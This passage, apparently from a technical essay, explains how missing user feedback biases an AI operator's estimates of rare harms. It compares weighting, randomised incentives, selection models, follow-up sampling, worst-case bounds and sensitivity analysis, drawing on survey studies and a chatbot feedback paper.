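Later work gives response rates more weight. *Against All Odds* cites Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that higher response rates were associated with less bias. Wagner (2017), in *Response rates and responsive design*, quotes a reanalysis that calls response rates poor predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant". He concludes that high response rates appear to limit how large the bias can get.

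For a rare harm, they mainly limit it in one direction. The table below gives the lowest and highest rates the operator could measure in the example, depending on which users do not respond. The true rate is always 1.0 per 1,000.

| Overall response rate | Lowest possible measured rate, per 1,000 | Highest possible measured rate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.1 |
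| 99.95% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A response rate high enough to measure a common outcome offers little protection against missing a rare harm. If 90% of a million conversations get a response, the operator can't overstate the harm by much, but it could still miss all of it, because all 1,000 harmful conversations could be among the 100,000 without a response. For an outcome that occurs in half of all conversations, the same response rate would keep the measured figure between 44% and 56%.

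### Testing silence against earlier answers

In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) tested whether distress makes people stop answering. They sent ten prompts a day for a week to 91 people starting psychotherapy in Germany, asking them to rate their suicidal thoughts and their sense of being trapped. The patients answered 85% of the prompts. Neither earlier suicidal thoughts (*P* = .86) nor an earlier sense of being trapped (*P* = .10) significantly predicted a missed prompt. The team concluded that the answers were probably missing at random, meaning that the recorded data could account for the gaps.

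The team had already excluded 23 patients who answered fewer than half of their prompts, the group most likely to reveal a link between distress and not responding. It had also excluded anyone in an acute suicidal crisis at recruitment, and 99 of 212 eligible patients had declined or could not be reached. Participants could earn up to 110 euros, depending on how many prompts they answered. This incentive, which users of an AI product do not have, may have kept distressed patients responding.

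A smaller study found a link in the opposite direction. Van Lier, Noordzij and colleagues (2022), in *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses*, followed ten people in treatment for alcohol problems for 100 days. Participants who reported more lapses into drinking also answered more surveys. But they could report a lapse only by answering, so frequent responders had more chances to report one. The study compared different people, so it can't show whether someone skips surveys on the days they drink. The team excluded three participants with low response rates from its main analyses. One had answered only 19% of the expected surveys, yet reported 19 lapses, and craving in 93% of the answers.

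Even with perfect data, earlier answers can't show what a missing answer would have been. Suppose a harmful conversation doesn't make a user's next one more likely to be harmful. Users who reported harm yesterday will then answer today's prompt 5% of the time, like everyone else. The operator will find no link between reporting harm earlier and not answering today, however many users it studies, even though a harmful conversation today cuts the response rate from 5% to 2%.

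The test can detect a difference in response rates if harm tends to recur. If a user who reported harm has a 30% chance of experiencing it again in the next conversation, the expected response rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.1%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 5%, the operator would have to follow up about 4,400 users who had reported harm. At 20 reports a day, reaching that number would take about seven months.

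The outpatients' answers had the same limitation. When a patient rated their suicidal thoughts one point above their usual level at one prompt, their rating at the next was on average only about 0.4 points above it. An earlier rating was therefore a weak guide to how the patient felt when they missed a prompt.

The operator's data are equally consistent with very different amounts of harm. Suppose the operator has 49,950 answers reporting no harm, 20 reporting harm and 950,030 conversations without an answer.

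| Assumed relative response rate | Harmful conversations among the silent ones | True rate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 980 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 380 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.13 |

All three rows would produce the same answers. To tell which is closest to the truth, the operator needs another source of information about the conversations that received no answers.

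## Correcting for missing labels afterwards

That other source can be an assumption or a further round of data collection. Some statisticians model who responds and use the model to fill in the missing answers. Others object that the collected answers aren't enough to tell whether such a model is right. They prefer to follow up with a random sample of the users who didn't respond, or to report the full range of rates consistent with the data.

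### Weighting by what the operator knows

The most common correction assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that only recorded traits such as device, topic and length affect who answers. The earlier example with phones and desktops meets this condition. The operator estimates each conversation's chance of a response from these traits and divides each answer by that chance.

Weighting removes much less of the bias when the harm itself affects whether users respond. Suppose again that users answer after 5% of harmless conversations and 2% of harmful ones, so the measured rate of harm is 0.4 per 1,000 instead of 1.0. The operator weights the responses using the best information it has, which is the classifier that flags 1% of conversations and catches 800 of the 1,000 harms.

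| Group | Conversations | Answers | Reports of harm | Harmful conversations implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 476 | 16 | 336 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 49,494 | 4 | 80 |

Weighting raises the estimate only from 400 to 416 harmful conversations, because the two groups have almost the same response rate, 4.8% and 5.0%. The bias comes from the difference in response rates between harmful and harmless conversations within each group. A classifier that could separate harmful from harmless conversations would let the weighting correct this bias, but the users' answers would then be unnecessary.

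Weighting can even increase the bias, as a Norwegian survey shows. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a random sample of adults invited by the national statistics agency to an online survey about work during the first Covid lockdown. Just under half took part. The agency could link everyone it had invited to administrative records, so the researchers knew the earnings and employment of people who never answered.

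Participants earned more than the population and were more likely to have a job. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often made the errors larger. Among people offered the highest rewards for taking part, the true share who had lost their jobs was 9.1%. The unweighted answers overstated it by 2.1 percentage points, and the weighted answers by 4.6 points. The team tried many other ways of adjusting for known traits, including machine learning, but substantial bias always remained.

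### Randomised rewards as a test for bias

The Norwegian survey also included a test for nonresponse bias that needs no administrative records. The agency randomly assigned people a 0% to 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey. Participation was 45.7% among those offered nothing and 51.6% among those with the best chances. Because the groups were assigned at random, their participants should have given the same answers on average without nonresponse bias. But 7.5% of participants offered nothing reported applying for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chances.

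The operator can also work out what the extra participants are like. If a reward raises the response rate from *a*₀ to *a*₁ and the measured rate from *y*₀ to *y*₁, then

rate among the persuaded = (*a*₁*y*₁ − *a*₀*y*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

In Norway this gives about a third, so people who answered only because of the reward were roughly four times as likely to have applied for benefits as those who answered without a reward.

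The calculation assumes that everyone who would answer without a reward would also answer if offered one. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015), a statistics paper that uses survey incentives as an example, attributes this assumption to survey experts and notes a dispute over whether rewards change the quality of answers. If they do, a difference between the groups could come from changed answers rather than from who responded. In Norway, 98% of answers about benefit applications matched the records, and this share hardly varied with the reward.

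Higher participation did not reduce the bias. Without a reward, participants' average earnings before the lockdown were 18% above the population's, and with the highest rewards they were 30% above. Reminders had the opposite effect, bringing in people with lower earnings and less employment. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants saw the invitation but had better uses for their time, while others never saw it and had weaker ties to the labour market. An AI operator probably has both kinds of nonparticipant, since some users dismiss a request for feedback and others leave before it appears.

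Airbnb ran a similar experiment, described in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023). It randomly selected some listings without reviews and offered their guests a $25 coupon for writing one. The coupon produced more reviews and more negative ones. This fits with unhappy guests being less likely to review unprompted, contrary to the usual expectation that complaints dominate.

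For a rare harm, this test needs very many prompts. Suppose a reward doubles the response rate from 5% to 10% and raises the measured rate of harm from 0.4 to 0.6 per 1,000. If the operator prompts users after each of a million conversations a day and offers the reward in a random half, it needs about six days for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it prompts users after only 10,000 conversations a day, it needs about a year and a half.

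The test works only if the reward affects who answers. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomised four features, including an advance postcard and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together they had no detectable effect on response (*p* = 0.418), so the researchers could not use them to correct the results and instead used records of repeated contact attempts.

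Finding no difference between the groups doesn't prove that the answers are unbiased either. In Norway, an estimated 48% of people would have answered neither for the highest reward nor after the reminder, and comparing participants can't reveal what these people would have said.

### Models in which the harm affects the response

The economist James Heckman published the best-known model for such cases in 1979. It has one equation for the outcome and another for whether a person responds, and it allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. An operator could use it to estimate how strongly harm and non-response are related, instead of assuming that they are unrelated.

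To see how this works, imagine ordering all conversations by how readily the user would answer, from *u* = 0 for the most willing to *u* = 1 for the least. Let *m*(*u*) be the rate of harm at position *u*. With a response rate of *p*, the operator hears only from users below *p*, so

measured rate = (1/*p*) × ∫₀ᵖ *m*(*u*) d*u*

true prevalence = ∫₀¹ *m*(*u*) d*u*

A randomised reward raises *p* and reveals a little more of the curve. The model has to supply the rest.

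In the example, the measured rate is 0.4 per 1,000 at a response rate of 5% and 0.6 at 10%. The formula for persuaded users gives a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 among those who answer only when the response rate rises from 5% to 10%. The remaining 90% of conversations have no answers, so the overall estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond 10%.

| Assumed shape of *m*(*u*) | Estimated prevalence, per 1,000 |
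|---|---|
| Stays at 0.8 for everyone who doesn't answer | 0.78 |
| Follows the normal curve used in Heckman's model | 1.7 |
| Rises in a straight line | 4.2 |

All three shapes reproduce both measured rates exactly, so collecting more answers at these response rates would not help the operator choose among them. Statisticians call the choice of shape an untestable assumption. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states the general result that when data are missing not at random, nobody can identify the quantity of interest from the observed data without some assumption. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) states that nobody can check a model of missingness against the observed data.

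The Norwegian records provide a rare outside check, showing that 57% of the population had a job before the lockdown. Using only participants' answers and the randomised rewards, a straight-line extrapolation put employment at 77%, and Heckman's model put it at 83%. People whom the reward persuaded to take part were more likely to have jobs, and both methods extended that trend to everyone who did not respond. But many of those who did not respond had weaker ties to work, so the curve must have turned down beyond the range of the data.

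Dutz and colleagues then built a model that separates people who decline from people who never see the invitation, using the rewards to learn about the first group and the timing of reminders to learn about the second. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those of the other methods. This is the best argument for modelling, because it shows that a model can improve when it reflects why people don't respond. But the team designed it after seeing from the records that simpler models had failed, and an AI operator has no such records of harm.

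Researchers still use Heckman's correction when they have suitable data. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers, randomised rewards and reminders, both of which significantly changed who completed the survey. This provides the variation the method needs, but the shape of the curve beyond the last respondent is still an assumption.

An operator may also be able to use its existing records of rating requests to correct for missing labels. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) tracks each person's accumulated requests and responses, and uses the requests as the factor that changes who answers. It shows that giving some people more requests at random is not enough when responses depend on time, and not necessary when they don't. An operator should therefore store the date and outcome of every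 prompt, including ignored ones, instead of only the final rating.

### A correction for thumbs ratings

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this kind of modelling to chatbots. The method sorts conversations into topics, then uses Bayesian models to estimate the share of good replies in each. A Bayesian model combines data with a prior, a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs before seeing the data.

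Each topic has three unknowns: the share of good replies *q*, the response rate after a good reply *r*₊, and the response rate after a bad one *r*₋. If thumbs always match the quality of the reply, the operator observes only two quantities:

share of replies with a thumbs-up = *q* × *r*₊

share of replies with a thumbs-down = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Suppose 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. All of the following are possible.

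| Share of good replies | Response rate after a good reply | Response rate after a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 50% |

The team tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers that GPT-4 has scored. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the 20,000 sampled answers good. No users had rated these answers, so the team simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones within each topic. The team dropped about half of the answers because the topic sorting left them unclassified.

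The simulated thumbs alone gave an estimate of 26% good answers, and weighting by topic raised this to 38%. Four Bayesian models with weak priors did no better overall. Three gave between 30% and 37% and the fourth gave 85%, so they missed the truth by 22 to 33 percentage points. A fifth model gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It did better because the team had supplied two quantities from outside, a response rate of about 7% after good replies and a rate about 2.5 times as high after bad ones.

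In 50 further simulations, the fifth model's interval contained the true value every time. But the supplied quantities were close to the ones the team had built into the simulation. The simulated response rate after good replies varied evenly between 2% and 12%, averaging 7%, and the relative response rate ranged from 1 to 10, with a median of about 3.2. When the team instead made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the fifth model was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average of the thumbs was off by 2.5.

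Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can get both quantities from its dashboard. However, a dashboard shows how many conversations get a thumbs-up, not how many good replies do. Converting one into the other requires guessing what share of replies are good. They suggest 50%, and argue that this guess causes little error if the true share is between 30% and 70%.

For a rare harm, the guess determines the estimate. In the example, the operator has 20 reports of harm and 49,950 answers reporting none, a ratio of 0.0004. If half of all conversations were harmful, that ratio would also be the relative response rate, so the shortcut sets the prior at 0.0004. With that prior, the model will estimate that about half of all conversations are harmful, which is the original guess. The operator would need a relative response rate from a better source, and an interval more than 30 percentage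 points wide would still be too wide to measure a harm of 0.1%.

The team also compared how well the models predicted the simulated feedback. A model that missed the true quality by 26 points predicted the feedback almost as well as one that missed by 8, so an operator who chose a model because it predicted the feedback well could easily choose a bad one. The two authors recommend judging corrections on data where the truth is known, and suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have labelled.

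### Following up a random part of the silent users

Collecting such labels by design is the older approach. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, proposed taking a second sample from the people who had not returned a mail questionnaire. The researcher pursues these people by a more expensive method, and counts each of them for all the silent people they represent:

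estimated prevalence = (harms among answers + (*s*/*m*) × harms in follow-up)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of people asked, *s* is the number who stayed silent, and *m* is the number followed up. The estimate requires no model of who responds, even if harmed users are especially reluctant to, because the people followed up are chosen at random from those who stayed silent.

Suppose the operator prompts users after 10,000 conversations, 500 users answer, and reviewers label a random 200 of the other 9,500. Each of the 200 then represents 47.5 conversations without an answer. If about ten of the 10,000 conversations are harmful, and nearly all of those are among the 9,500, reviewers will find no harmful ones about four times in five. If they find one, it adds 47.5 to the estimated number of harmful conversations, or 4.75 per 1,000 to the estimated rate. The estimate is right on average, but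 any single estimate is nearly always wrong, as with the missed harms in automatic labelling.

Its standard error is 2.2 per 1,000, the same as the operator would have got by labelling 200 random conversations from the log without asking users anything. Because 95% of users are silent, the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the follow-up sample. To match the precision of 10,000 random labels, the operator would have to read nearly all the silent conversations.

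The operator can get a more precise estimate by using its classifier, which flags about 95 of the 9,500 silent conversations. If reviewers label all of those and 105 of the rest, they will find about eight harms, and the standard error will fall to about 1.4 per 1,000. This combines the follow-up with the stratified sampling described earlier. If a model has labelled every silent conversation, prediction-powered inference can use those labels in the same way.

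For harms that leave no evidence in the log, the operator would have to contact the users who didn't respond, perhaps by email or phone or with an offer of payment, and some still wouldn't respond. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, point out that the 1946 method assumes everyone contacted in the second round responds, which doesn't happen in modern surveys.

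In one round of the Canadian Social Survey, interviewers telephoned a random 75% of the people who had not answered online after two weeks. In another round, they telephoned 50%. The rest received only letters, emails and text messages. The survey gives extra weight to people who answered after being selected for calls, because they probably resemble the people in the other group who would have answered if someone had called them.

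In simulations based on the survey, an average of 56% of people responded with full follow-up and 40% without calls. Calling only a random part of the sample added little bias with the adapted weights, so the survey could save money by doing this. But the follow-up could not remove bias from unrecorded traits, such as how busy people were. Mather and colleagues also note that the survey has little information about nonrespondents beyond where they live and their type of dwelling.

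Follow-up therefore suits common harms, or harms that reviewers can recognise and a classifier can partly find. For a rare harm that only the user can report, the second round has the same problem of missing labels and a much smaller sample.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski takes the most cautious position. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (Manski, 2016), he criticises government agencies for reporting single figures that rely on assumptions about people who did not respond. The alternative is to calculate the lowest and highest values the missing answers allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means counting every missing answer first as "no" and then as "yes".

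With 20 reports of harm, 49,950 answers reporting none and 950,030 silent conversations, the calculation is

lowest rate = 20/1,000,000 = 0.002%

highest rate = (20 + 950,030)/1,000,000 = 95%

If there are no labelling errors, these bounds are certain to contain the true rate of 0.1%, but they exclude almost no other rate. The Norwegian survey had nearly ten times this response rate, and its bounds on employment before the lockdown still ran from 30% to 83%.

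The width of the bounds equals the share of missing answers, so they suit outcomes that are common compared with that share. For a harm that occurs in 1 per 1,000 conversations, even a 95% response rate would leave the upper limit about 50 times too high. Only reviewers are likely to come close to the response rate needed. If they skip ten of 10,000 sampled conversations, the bounds on that sample are 1 per 1,000 wide, which is as large as the harm rate. An operator who wants a defensible figure should get those ten missing labels before paying for more conversations.

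In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) want election pollsters to report a margin of error that includes nonresponse. This margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which combines sampling error with the worst possible bias. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (2024), they show that a midpoint estimate minimises this margin when the pollster knows nothing about nonrespondents.

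The midpoint is reasonable for a close election, but for the assistant it would be about 47.5%, or 475 times the true rate. Anyone who has read a few hundred random conversations would know that far fewer than half of them endanger the user. It is therefore as wrong to assume that the operator knows nothing as to assume that they can be fully confident in a model.

Dominitz and Manski also calculate the margin when a pollster has partial knowledge that limits the possible range of nonrespondents' opinions. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) similarly begin with intervals based on very weak assumptions about who takes part in a study, and narrow them with information about the whole population. An operator has some information of this kind, such as the share of all conversations that take place on phones.

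Even mild assumptions can make bounds wrong, however. For the Norwegian data, Dutz and colleagues assumed that people who did not respond differed from participants in the same direction as reluctant participants differed from willing ones. The assumption made the bounds much narrower, but they missed the true values for all six outcomes.

### Assuming a range for the relative response rate

A sensitivity analysis states how much harm could affect the response and reports the rates that follow. With *R* again standing for the relative response rate, the earlier approximation for a rare harm rearranges to

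true prevalence ≈ measured rate/*R*

If the operator assumes that *R* lies between one third and three, a measured rate of 0.4 per 1,000 implies a true rate between 0.13 and 1.2 per 1,000. That range is wide but far narrower than 0.002% to 95%, and it contains the true rate of 1.0 per 1,000. Sampling error from a day with only 20 reports widens the range to between 0.08 and 1.9 per 1,000.

Nothing in the answers justifies the limits of one third and three. The operator can partly avoid defending them by reporting the value of *R* at which its decision would change. If it would withdraw the assistant at 2 per 1,000, the measured 0.4 per 1,000 is reassuring unless harmed users answer less than one fifth as often as others. If its limit is 0.5 per 1,000, the figure is reassuring only if *R* is above 0.8. Colleagues and outsiders can argue about whether *R* is above these values, even if nobody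 can settle the question from the survey.

Reviewers can sometimes narrow the range. Under the best split of 10,000 daily labels described earlier, they find about 129 harmful conversations a day among the flagged ones. If the operator has prompted users after every conversation, it can look up how many of those users answered. Over a month, about 78 of about 3,900 harmful conversations would have answers, a response rate of 2%. Comparing this with 5% for harmless conversations puts *R* between about 0.3 and 0.5. The true rate would then be between about 0.8 and 1.3 per 1,000, before allowing for sampling error in the measured rate.

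This calculation is most useful for conversations that reviewers are not allowed to read. If users have withheld 400,000 conversations but still receive prompts, the operator can correct the rate they report by dividing it by the *R* it has measured elsewhere. This assumes that harmed users in both groups are equally reluctant to respond, and that flagged and unflagged harms have the same *R*. The operator also needs a separate *R* for each kind of harm.

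An operator comparing two versions of the assistant can often make a weaker assumption. It may not know much about *R* but have good reason to think that a new version, with the same prompt and similar users, hasn't changed it by more than a factor of 1.5. If the measured rate then rises from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000, the true rate has risen by a factor of between 1.67 and 3.75. The operator still doesn't know how common the harm is, but, sampling error aside, it can be confident that the new version is worse.
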